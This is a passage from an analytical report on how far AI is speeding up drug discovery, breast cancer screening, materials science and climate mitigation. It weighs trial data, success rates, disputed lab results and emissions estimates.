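| Discovery takes 18 months and every later step takes half as long | 5.5 years | 2.2 times |

*AI Meets IPF*, written by Insilico's staff, reports that the company now takes 13 months on average to find a drug candidate, against an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. Finding a candidate in 13 months instead of 18 would shorten the 12-year schedule to approval by only about 4%.

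Avoiding failures could matter more than saving time. At the FDA's rates, companies have to start trials of about 16 drugs to get one through phase 3. If AI raised the phase 1 success rate from 70% to 85%, they would need about 13. If it doubled the phase 2 rate to 66%, they would need only 8. Cheaper discovery reduces the total cost much less. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* gives an industry estimate of about $150,000 for rentosertib's discovery but warns that it should be treated with caution. Even if the estimate is right, the company still has to pay for rentosertib's trials and those of every candidate that fails.

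### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the clearest test of AI drug discovery so far, because AI was used to find its target as well as design its molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal disease that scars the lungs. Insilico's software analysed data from scarred tissue and identified a protein called TNIK as the target. Generative AI, which produces new designs rather than selecting from a list, then proposed molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes this work and a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers, who tolerated the drug well.

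The phase 2a trial gave 71 patients either rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Researchers assigned the patients at random, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting what. The trial's main purpose was to check safety, and AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) gives these results:

| Treatment | Patients | Had any adverse event | Had a serious adverse event |
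|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

An adverse event is any medical problem that appears during treatment, whether or not the drug caused it. Serious events were about twice as common on the 60 mg dose as on placebo, but there were so few patients that the difference could be due to chance. Liver damage and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

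The same 60 mg dose had the most encouraging effect on the lungs. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, normally falls as the disease gets worse. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group. *TechBio 3.0* puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 mL.

The two groups differed by about 119 mL, but the estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably consistent with the data, ran from 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the 60 mg group and from −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. Those intervals imply a rough range of −10 to 250 mL for the difference, so the trial doesn't quite rule out that the drug had no effect. The 98.4 mL figure is a change from the patients' own starting point. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*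 overstates the evidence by describing it as a statistically significant gain over placebo. The results on quality of life were mostly inconclusive, although patients on 60 mg reported less trouble with coughing.

The phase 3 trial should give a much better answer. It will compare once-daily rentosertib with placebo in 320 patients at 47 centres in China for 52 weeks, and measure how fast their lung capacity declines, according to *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026). The first patient received a dose in September 2026, and AIAIAI.FYI lists the main results as due in October 2029. One of the lead investigators expects approval to take three to four years from the start of the trial if all goes well, which is at least twice as long as all the discovery work took.

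Doctors already have three approved drugs for IPF. The newest, nerandomilast, won US approval in October 2025. A trial against placebo can show that rentosertib works, but not that it works better than those drugs. McTiernan notes that rentosertib acts on the disease differently, so doctors might one day combine it with one of the approved drugs, though Insilico has released no data on combinations.

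### Zasocitinib and the "AI-discovered" label

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a daily pill for plaque psoriasis, a disease in which the immune system causes scaly patches on the skin. The pill blocks TYK2, a protein that helps drive the inflammation. The Japanese company Takeda compared it with placebo and with apremilast, an older pill, in two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 patients. After 16 weeks, 71.4% and 69.2% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 10.7% and 12.6% on placebo and 32.1% and 29.7% on apremilast (Medical Dialogues, *Zasocitinib Shows Strong Efficacy in Plaque Psoriasis in Phase 3 trials*). More than 90% of the patients who responded kept the benefit through week 60 (AJMC, 2026).

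Takeda then compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, the only approved drug that blocks the same protein, in a trial with 606 participants. After 16 weeks, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on the older drug. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA has given the application a faster, priority review and will decide in mid-March 2027.

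These results are far stronger than rentosertib's, but AI's role in them is less clear. The drug began as a joint project of Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger in 2016. In Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor*, the main tool is physics-based simulation, which uses the forces between atoms to calculate how strongly a molecule will bind. Nimbus combined such simulations with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Graham Heap, a Takeda executive, gave AI much of the credit in an interview with Dermatology Times. Peter Tummino, who runs research at Nimbus, would not call a compound that dates from 2020 the "first AI-approved drug", according to AIAIAI.FYI.

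Tummino's caution seems right. Scientists already knew that TYK2 was a promising target, so the computers had to solve only the chemistry. Approval would show that computer-aided design can produce an excellent drug, but it would provide little evidence that AI can find new causes of disease. Discovery took about four years, and testing and review will have taken nearly seven, which also fits the 12-year schedule fairly well.

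### Failures and success rates

Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug never got beyond an early trial. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment BEN-2293 was safe in a phase 2a trial in 2023 but did no better than placebo against itching and inflammation.

The best-known count, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs (88%) had passed phase 1 and 4 of 10 (40%) had passed phase 2. The phase 1 rate looks much better than the historical average, which the blogger Dubach (2026) puts at 40% to 65%. The phase 2 rate is about average.

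With only 24 drugs, however, the true phase 1 success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97%, and the low end is slightly below the FDA's usual figure of 70%. For phase 2, with only ten drugs, the range is about 12% to 74%, so AI could have doubled the chance of success or cut it in half. If the pattern is real, it suggests that AI is good at designing safe molecules that the body handles well, but no better than other methods at finding ones that treat the disease. Companies may also have chosen easier projects for their first AI drugs, which would make the method look better than it is.

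Generate Biomedicines is testing an antibody for severe asthma in two phase 3 trials of 786 people each. Patients would need a dose only every six months. The company says it used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly and last longer. The main results should arrive in late 2028 or early 2029.

### Isomorphic Labs before its first trials

Investors have put billions of dollars into Isomorphic Labs, which has not yet reported a trial in people. Alphabet founded the company in 2021 to build on AlphaFold. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May and announced on 17 November that it had raised another $5 billion (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). These were the two largest investments in biotechnology this year, according to *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026).

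The company reports positive results from preclinical work (tests before trials in people) on cancer and immune diseases, but its announcement gives no data. Its drug-design system has better benchmark scores than AlphaFold 3. According to Dubach, it succeeded 50% of the time on the hardest test of how drug molecules fit their targets, compared with 23% for AlphaFold 3. That should help chemists design molecules, but phase 2 trials also test whether they chose the right target.

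Isomorphic's partners are more cautious than its investors. Its deals with drug companies could be worth more than $4 billion, but Dubach counts only $82.5 million paid upfront, and nearly all the rest depends on future success. The company had aimed to have its first drugs ready for trials by late 2026, and in its November statement it still describes trials as a future step.

### AI in breast cancer screening

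The strongest evidence that AI already helps patients comes from screening rather than drugs. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a trial called MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to screening with AI. The AI sorted the scans by risk, so one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The AI also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas.

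The final results appeared in January in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
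| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The benefit was larger for women with extremely dense breasts, whose tumours are harder to see on an X-ray. For them, screening with AI found 71.1% of cancers, compared with 60% for standard reading, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

The trial's main measure was the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, because those are cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly. The number was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had set out to show only that AI was no worse than two radiologists, and they did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the cancers found later were less often aggressive or advanced in the AI group.

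Finding more cancers doesn't always save lives, because some grow too slowly to cause harm. The rates imply that screening with AI found about 75 more cancers than standard reading, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers were therefore probably ones that a later screening would have caught or that might never have caused harm. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel still sees a benefit, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Doctors can usually treat such tumours successfully, but the trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

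MASAI tested a specialised system that reads images and leaves the decisions to doctors. It therefore supports the argument that some medical benefits don't require general or autonomous AI. The system reached patients quickly because it improved an existing service, whereas a new drug has to be tested from the beginning.

### What cures for most diseases would require

Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, between 2031 and 2036. On the 12-year schedule, a drug would reach patients in mid-2036 if its discovery began today and took only 18 months. To meet even the 2036 date, companies would have to start work on nearly all the cures almost immediately, and most of those cures would have to succeed on the first attempt. Meeting the 2031 date would require much shorter trials, or cures that are already in trials.

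Amodei argued in 2024 that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Very effective drugs do need smaller trials. When researchers compare the average result in two groups, the number of patients they need is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a trial that needs 400 patients would need only 100 if the effect were twice as large. The smaller trial would be cheaper and could find its patients sooner, but a treatment that patients must take for a year would still need at least a year of testing.

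The first Covid-19 vaccines show how fast testing can go. Researchers designed them early in 2020, and regulators authorised them before the end of the year. But governments paid companies to prepare later steps before earlier ones had finished, and the trials soon had clear results because so many people were catching the virus. Dementia develops over many years, so researchers would need an early sign that reliably predicts who will get it before they could test prevention nearly as fast.

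There is less evidence for reversing ageing. Insilico considered links to ageing when it chose rentosertib's target, but its trials measure the drug's effect on one lung disease. Testing whether a drug extends healthy people's lives would take much longer. Suppose a trial enrolled 10,000 people in their sixties, each with a 1% yearly chance of death, and gave half of them a drug that cut deaths by a fifth. After five years, about 200 people in the treated group would have died, compared with 250 in the other. That difference would be just about enough to rule out chance, and a drug with only this effect would add a few years to life. To reach Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years, people would have to keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for centuries.

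### What better health is worth

Even modest medical progress is worth a great deal by economists' usual methods. Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel set out the standard approach in *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006). They work out how much people would pay for a better chance of being alive, and in good health, at each future age. In simplified form, the value of a medical advance to one person is

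sum over future years of (value of a year of life × increase in the chance of being alive ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ),

where t is the number of years from now and r is the discount rate. They set the value of a year of life so that the totals match the value of a statistical life. An advance that makes life healthier raises the value of each year instead of the chance of being alive. Adding up the results for everyone alive, and for people not yet born, gives the value to society.

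Suppose a woman has a 10% chance of dying of cancer ten years from now, and a cure would give her another 20 years. If each year is worth $200,000 and the discount rate is 3%, the cure is worth about $221,000 to her today. If heart disease would kill her after ten of those years, the cure is worth about $127,000. A cure for heart disease would therefore make the cancer cure more valuable. Murphy and Topel emphasise this effect, which suggests that an AI able to treat many diseases would be worth more than the sum of its separate cures.

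"The Value of Health and Longevity", a 2006 paper by Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel, estimates that longer lives added about $3.2 trillion a year to Americans' wealth between 1970 and 2000, or about half of GDP. Higher medical spending offset roughly a third of the gain. The paper values a permanent 1% cut in cancer deaths at nearly $500 billion.

Dana Goldman and colleagues estimated in 2013 that slowing ageing enough to add 2.2 years to American life expectancy would be worth $7.1 trillion over fifty years. *The Economic Value of Targeting Aging* (2021), by Andrew Scott, Martin Ellison and David Sinclair, valued one extra year at $38 trillion and ten at $367 trillion. Per year of life gained, the second estimate is more than ten times the first, so these estimates depend heavily on how many future people they include and how they value better health. Both studies calculated what slower ageing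 would be worth without trying to show that it is possible.

A simpler calculation counts the deaths that earlier treatment would avoid. The following is an illustration, not a forecast. Breast cancer kills about 700,000 women a year, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Suppose AI brings forward by five years a treatment that would prevent half of these deaths:

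| Assumption | Breast cancer deaths avoided |
|---|---|
| Every patient in the world gets the treatment | 700,000 × 50% × 5 = 1,750,000 |
| Only 40% of patients ever get it | 700,000 |
| Only 40% get it, and it is a drug just entering phase 1, with a 6% chance of success | 42,000 on average |

Slow distribution would not change these totals much if it were equally slow in both cases, because each stage would still happen five years sooner. But cutting discovery from four years to 18 months would shorten the 12-year schedule by only 2.5 years. With that gain instead of five years, every number in the table would fall by half.

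## What AI could do for materials and climate

New materials don't have to go through trials in patients, so AI might help industry sooner than it helps medicine. Cheaper batteries, better solar cells and cleaner cement would also help limit climate change. AI models have proposed hundreds of thousands of new crystals, but chemists have made few of them. Most of the emissions cuts that researchers expect from AI by 2035 depend on how widely people use fairly ordinary systems.

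### How models propose new crystals

A crystal is a pattern of atoms that repeats in every direction. Elements can combine in far too many ways for chemists to try them all, so chemists use computers to predict which combinations would hold together.

The best-known system for discovering new materials is GNoME, which Google DeepMind released in 2023. Its developers trained it on about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project, a public database, according to *EmpireDB* (2024). GNoME proposes candidates by altering known crystals and by random search. Neural networks estimate each candidate's energy, and a slower calculation based on quantum mechanics then checks the promising ones. *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025) explains that the results go back into the training data, so each round of estimates improves on the last. Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023)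 reported that GNoME learned from crystals with up to four elements but could also find ones with five or six. That suggests it had learned general rules and not just memorised examples.

Energy matters because atoms tend to settle into the arrangement with the lowest energy. Suppose a compound of two elements has an energy of −1.00 electronvolts (eV) per atom, and the lowest-energy mixture of other known compounds with the same proportions of the two elements is at −0.95. The compound counts as stable because breaking it into that mixture would take energy. If someone later finds a mixture at −1.02, the compound no longer counts as stable. Researchers call the boundary formed by all the lowest-energy compounds the convex hull.

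GNoME found 381,000 new crystals on the stability boundary, which brought the total to 421,000. Google DeepMind later included crystals up to 0.001 eV per atom above the boundary, and the public file grew to 554,054 entries. These counts come from *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (2026), which compares two standard ways of approximating how electrons behave. The two methods disagree about which of GNoME's crystals are stable, and how much they disagree depends on the elements involved. A crystal very close to the boundary could therefore be stable according to one method and unstable according to the other.

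Other systems start with the property a user wants. Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals that should have, for example, a particular hardness or magnetic strength.

### Are the predictions new and useful?

The materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined GNoME's predictions in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found "scant evidence" of any proposed compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

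*Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared 5,000 of GNoME's crystals with 81,531 chemical formulas that experimenters had recorded since 1980. Only 3.6% of the crystals used the same set of elements as any recorded formula, but 76.8% combined their elements in familiar ratios, so the novelty was mostly in which elements GNoME combined. Such crystals might still be valuable, because changing one element can completely change how a material behaves. The 5,000 were a selected sample, and the full set may be less novel.

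It is also unclear how many of the crystals could be made. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) used a machine-learning model to estimate that 347,833 of the 554,054 structures, or 63%, could be. It also found 17 that chemists had recently made. These confirm that GNoME can predict real materials, but they don't give a success rate, because chemists have never tried to make most of the others.

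### From a stable crystal to a product

Predicting that a crystal is stable doesn't show how to make it. Chemists usually make such crystals by grinding powders together and heating them, but the powders may form a different material first and then stop reacting. A search limited to the most stable crystals would also miss some very useful ones. Diamond, for example, is slightly less stable than graphite at normal pressure, yet diamonds last for billions of years.

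Even a successful synthesis rarely produces a pure material. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026) draws on 240 laboratory syntheses and reports one result in detail. The target was LLZO, a ceramic that conducts lithium ions and could replace the flammable liquid in batteries. The sample was 91.4% LLZO, and the rest was two unwanted compounds.

LLZO, which chemists first reported as useful in 2007, shows how much work comes after discovery. A battery company has to check that the material conducts well, doesn't react with the other parts and survives thousands of charges. It then has to make thin sheets without cracks, in huge quantities, at a price that can compete with cheap liquid electrolytes. If an AI had proposed LLZO in an afternoon, it would have saved little of the time this work takes.

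*The data-only illusion in materials discovery* (Smit and Garcia, 2026) argues that AI needs deep chemical knowledge to succeed in materials science, because the field has too little data and synthesis is too complex. More capable AI might supply some of that knowledge itself. It would still need experiments to learn which recipes fail, since chemists seldom publish their failures.

### The dispute over A-Lab

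A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, was built to close the gap between predicting materials and making them. Software chooses a recipe, and robots mix the powders, heat them and examine the product with X-rays. If the result is poor, the software chooses another recipe. In 2023 its developers reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of 58 new compounds that they had picked using data from the Materials Project and Google DeepMind.

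Other chemists doubted that A-Lab's software had identified the compounds correctly. X-rays scatter from a crystal in a pattern that depends on where its atoms are, and the software searches for the mixture of crystals that best fits the pattern. Many of the predicted compounds had two metals in strict alternation, but in real samples such metals often mix at random. The fit can be ambiguous because a known material with randomly mixed metals can produce nearly the same pattern as a new one in which they alternate.

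Leeman and colleagues concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The A-Lab team has since published a correction. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the amended result as 36 compounds from 57 targets and notes that four compounds remain inconclusive. It still treats the experiment as good evidence that robots can run a long series of syntheses. The dispute therefore weakens the claim that A-Lab discovered new materials much more than the claim that it automated their synthesis.

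At A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 310 years to try GNoME's 381,000 crystals. A hundred laboratories could do it in about three years. More funding could therefore make synthesis much faster, but someone would still have to identify the products correctly and work out whether they were useful.

A-Lab's newer work relies more on people. *The Precursor Genome* (2026) presents X-ray scans of 1,035 samples that show how pairs of ingredients react. Human experts graded the software's interpretations and redid those they thought were wrong. This makes the data more trustworthy, but the laboratory can produce only as much as experts have time to check.

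### The strongest laboratory results

The most useful recent results come from improving materials that chemists already knew. A robotic system called Rainbow made 3,648 batches of perovskite nanocrystals, tiny crystals that glow in a colour that depends on their size and composition. It searched for the brightest and purest light at six target colours, then scaled up production 30-fold. Rainbow's developers measured the light itself, which a screen maker would care about, so their result is closer to a product than a list of stable crystals is. But Rainbow started from a promising family of materials, and 30 times a laboratory sample is still a small amount.

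Evidence for new crystals is less clear. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) describes using AI to choose crystals that seemed possible to make, and then making some of them. One was an oxide of yttrium, manganese and iron. The predicted crystal explained several features of the sample's X-ray pattern that known compounds could not, which is good evidence that it was present. The sample also contained yttrium oxide, iron oxide and versions of the predicted crystal with randomly mixed metals. Unlike in the first A-Lab study, people checked which compounds the software had considered and tried alternative explanations.

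Like GPT-5's protein experiments, these studies had no comparison team working without AI, so they don't show how much time it saved.

### The study that MIT disowned

For six months, researchers thought they had a good answer to that question. In November 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper about a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the student claimed that teams with an AI tool produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and created 17% more product innovations than teams without it. Newspapers and scientific journals covered the results widely.

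In May 2025 MIT disowned the paper, stating in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who were thanked in the paper, had raised concerns about it with the university. They asked people to stop relying on its findings.

The claims seemed believable partly because they fitted what economists expected. AI appeared to increase discoveries a lot and finished products much less, as it would if development and manufacturing were bottlenecks. That pattern may still be right, but this paper provides no support for it. Forecasts from late 2024 and early 2025 may have relied on the figures, so it is worth checking whether they did before trusting their predictions about AI and research.

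### How AI could cut emissions

AI could probably help with climate change sooner by improving electricity grids than by finding better materials. Grid operators have to match supply to demand at every moment, which is harder when the power comes from wind and sun. If AI helps them forecast the weather accurately, they need fewer gas plants on standby. AI can also help them send more power safely through existing lines. In its work on energy and AI, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, estimates that wide use of existing applications could save the electricity sector up to $110 billion a year and free up 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity.

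Other savings come from using less energy for the same task. The IEA's *AI and climate change* gives typical figures. Smarter control of heating and cooling can save about 10% of a building's energy, and better routes and driving can save 5% to 10% of a vehicle's. Adjusting a cement kiln's fuel mix can improve its efficiency by more than 2%. AI can also spot methane leaks from oil and gas wells in satellite images, so companies can repair them sooner.

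In transport, AI can match passengers who could share a car and suggest where to put charging stations. In food, it can search for plant proteins that taste more like meat. Cameras that recognise food waste already help chefs in more than 3,000 kitchens throw less away.

### Forecasting weather and floods

AI can also help people cope with the warming already happening by improving weather forecasts. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and uses physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. An AI model learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere usually leads to the next. Training the model takes a lot of computing, but each forecast then takes very little. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat Europe's leading conventional model on about 90% of the measures tested, and could produce a ten-day forecast in under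 a minute.

*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) describes several other uses of AI. Google's Flood Hub warns of river floods up to five days ahead in more than 80 countries. IceNet, built by the British Antarctic Survey and the Alan Turing Institute, forecasts sea ice more accurately than the best physics-based model.

Stern and colleagues estimate that floods cause $50 billion in damage a year. Their suggestion that such warnings allow people to avoid this damage is too optimistic, because people who evacuate still have to leave their houses behind. If warnings prevented a tenth of the damage, they would save $5 billion a year, as well as lives. Even that would depend on the warnings reaching people who trust them and have somewhere to go.

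AI forecasting models also learn from past weather, and the climate is changing. They may be least reliable for record-breaking heat or rain, when people most need a warning, so forecasters have good reason to keep running physics-based models as well.

### Two estimates of the savings

Stern and colleagues made the most ambitious of the detailed estimates. They estimated how much AI could cut emissions in 2035 from power, food and cars, which together produce nearly half of the world's greenhouse gases. They measured the cuts in billions of tonnes (Gt) of carbon dioxide equivalent, which converts other gases such as methane into the amount of CO₂ that would cause the same warming.

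| Sector | Emissions in 2023 | Yearly saving by 2035 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 15.3 Gt | 1.8 Gt | AI gets up to 20% more electricity from each unit of wind and solar capacity |
| Meat and dairy | 8.7 Gt | 0.9 to 3.0 Gt | AI makes alternative proteins much more popular |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 3.2 Gt | 0.5 to 0.6 Gt | More people share vehicles, and electric cars spread faster |
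| Total | 27.2 Gt | 3.2 to 5.4 Gt | |

Stern and colleagues based their method on the S-curve that new products usually follow, spreading slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. They rated how affordable, attractive and accessible each green product was on a five-step scale from −2 to 2, combined the ratings into a score, and used the S-curve to convert the score into a market share. They then judged how far AI would improve the ratings by 2035 and read the new share off the curve.

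For alternative proteins, the share in 2035 is 8% to 14% without extra help from AI. It rises to between 18% and 33% if AI improves taste and texture, and to between 27% and 50% if AI also makes the products as cheap as meat and milk. This product accounts for nearly all of the gap between the low and high totals. The S-curve shows what might follow if AI made these improvements to plant-based food, but provides no evidence that AI can make them.

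The power saving also needs careful interpretation. Stern and colleagues mention that DeepMind raised the economic value of wind energy by 20%, but better forecasts can make electricity more valuable without producing more of it. AI can't increase the amount of wind or sunlight, but it can reduce the power that operators waste and help them site and maintain equipment. A 20% gain in output would therefore be harder to achieve on grids that already waste little.

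The IEA's estimate is smaller and excludes any breakthroughs that AI might make before 2035. If industry, transport and buildings widely adopted AI applications that already exist, they would emit 1.4 Gt less CO₂ that year. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) reports that the IEA equates this to about 5% of that year's energy-related emissions.

The two estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Without food, Stern and colleagues' total falls to 2.3 or 2.4 Gt, most of it from wind and solar power. The IEA's 1.4 Gt is closer to a ceiling for today's applications than to a forecast. The agency warns that "there is currently no momentum" that would ensure wide adoption, so the real saving could be marginal.

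### Data centres and rebound effects

AI also uses a great deal of electricity. Data centres consumed 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and consumption by AI-focused ones grew by 50%. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 TWh for 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity. The agency's World Energy Outlook in November projected roughly 1,000 TWh if governments carry out their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

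*CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) bases the projection in its title on figures from the same outlook. Since data centres' electricity use would double, each unit of electricity would cause about 15% less CO₂ than now. The energy mix varies by region. In 2030, natural gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States, and coal nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China. In the European Union, renewables will supply around 70%. Some American developers are building their own gas plants because grid connections take too long.

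Data centres' emissions are still small globally. They were about 0.18 Gt when the IEA first reported on AI, and its central projection for 2035 is 0.35 Gt, or 2% of the electricity sector's emissions. IEA staff writing in RiEnergia estimate 0.5 Gt if AI spreads rapidly. All these figures include data centres' other work, such as storing files and streaming video.

Efficiency alone won't keep AI's total energy use down. In recent years, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold annually, but people have moved on to more demanding tasks. Generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If a task becomes ten times as efficient and a user replaces it with one that needs 1,000 times as much energy, consumption rises a hundredfold.

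Economists call this kind of response a rebound effect. Suppose AI cuts a car's fuel use by 10% per kilometre. If cheaper travel leads people to drive 4% further, they save only 6.4% of the fuel (0.9 × 1.04 = 0.936). If they drive 12% further, they burn slightly more than before. Self-driving cars could cause a large rebound effect, because people who can work or sleep in the car may stop taking trains and buses. Stern and colleagues leave rebound effects out of their calculation.

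A wider rebound comes from economic growth. The IEA estimates that if AI makes the economy grow faster, the world could use 1% to 4% more energy in 2035 than it otherwise would. It also estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules by then, about 3% of the energy that people and businesses consume. The extra growth alone could therefore cancel out this saving.

### A net calculation

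Combining the IEA's figures gives a rough estimate of AI's net effect on emissions in 2035. If 1.4 Gt is 5% of energy-related emissions, the total is about 28 Gt, so 1% more energy use adds 0.28 Gt and 4% more adds 1.12 Gt. In the low case below, companies adopt only a quarter of the energy-saving applications, while AI spreads rapidly everywhere else. In the high case, they adopt all of them and AI has little effect on growth.

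| Effect on emissions in 2035 | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Savings from existing applications | −0.35 Gt | −1.40 Gt |
| All data centres | +0.50 Gt | +0.35 Gt |
| Extra energy use from faster growth | +1.12 Gt | +0.28 Gt |
| Net effect | +1.27 Gt | −0.77 Gt |

AI could therefore raise energy-related emissions by about 4.5% or cut them by about 3%. If data centres and growth follow the high case, companies would have to adopt 45% of the applications to keep AI from raising emissions overall, but if they follow the low case, even full adoption would not be enough.

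The calculation probably overstates AI's emissions. It counts everything data centres do as AI, and it assumes the extra energy is no cleaner than average, although most of the extra demand would be in rich countries that are moving to cleaner power. Stern and colleagues' figures are much more favourable. Subtracting their estimate of 0.4 to 1.6 Gt for data centres from their estimated savings of 3.2 to 5.4 Gt leaves a net cut of 1.6 to 5.0 Gt.

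So far, events look more like the low case. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the energy sector is struggling to adopt AI while technology companies invest heavily in data centres. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier. Open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, so many developers can't get the data they need for their tools.

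### What is holding climate progress back

Even the larger savings would do little on their own to stop warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that every 1,000 Gt of CO₂ warms the world by about 0.45°C. Saving 1.4 Gt a year for 25 years would therefore prevent about 0.016°C of warming, and saving 5.4 Gt a year would prevent about 0.06°C. The world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, according to *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification* (Evans, 2026).

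Much of what would make a larger difference requires no new science. Renewables and nuclear power already supply 42% of the world's electricity and should supply half by 2030, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of clean-energy investment in 2023. Solar panels work there as well as anywhere, but lenders see African projects as risky and charge more for loans. Stern and colleagues suggest that AI could help by assessing those risks better. Better assessments would make loans cheaper only where lenders now overestimate the risk.

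Politics has moved the energy system in both directions this year. At the COP31 climate talks in November, governments failed to adopt a goal of 35% electrification by 2035. Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), subtitled "How the World Lost the Goal of 1.5°C", attributes much of the recent disruption to changes in American rhetoric and policy. Yet the wartime oil and gas crisis in the Strait of Hormuz did more for electrification this year than any new material. Evans reports that the crisis has led many countries to turn to electricity for energy security, and that global CO₂ emissions may have peaked in 2025.

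Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 will come from technologies that are now only prototypes or demonstrations. Engineers already know roughly how these technologies work, so the main task is to make them cheap and reliable. AI could speed that up, but someone must still pay for the first expensive factories.

The best argument that better research could get round political obstacles is that it could make clean products cheaper. A government needs a law to make people buy a cleaner product only when it costs more. If AI made clean steel or aviation fuel cheaper than the ordinary kind, companies would switch without a treaty. The argument is weaker for power lines and wind farms, which neighbours can block however cheap they are.

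### What more capable AI would add

Most of these benefits come from narrow tools such as GNoME, Rainbow, GraphCast and software that balances electricity grids. The savings in the IEA's estimate come from applications that already exist, so they would be available even if governments banned superintelligence. These savings should not count as a reason to accept the risks of building it.

More capable AI would add most where the main thing lacking is a cheap technology, as with removing CO₂ from the air. Evans reports that the world could still return to 1.5°C by 2100 after warming peaks at 1.7°C. If carbon removal alone lowered the temperature by that 0.2°C, it would have to remove about 440 Gt of CO₂. At $500 a tonne, that would cost about $220 trillion, roughly two years of world economic output. At $100 a tonne, it would cost $44 trillion. A discovery that lowered the price that far would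 be enormously valuable, but only if governments then paid for the removal, since there is little market for CO₂.

Advanced AI might also speed up construction, with robots that build factories and install solar panels. But it could make energy demand grow faster. If demand grew by 5% a year, it would double in about 14 years, and emissions would fall only if clean energy grew faster than demand.

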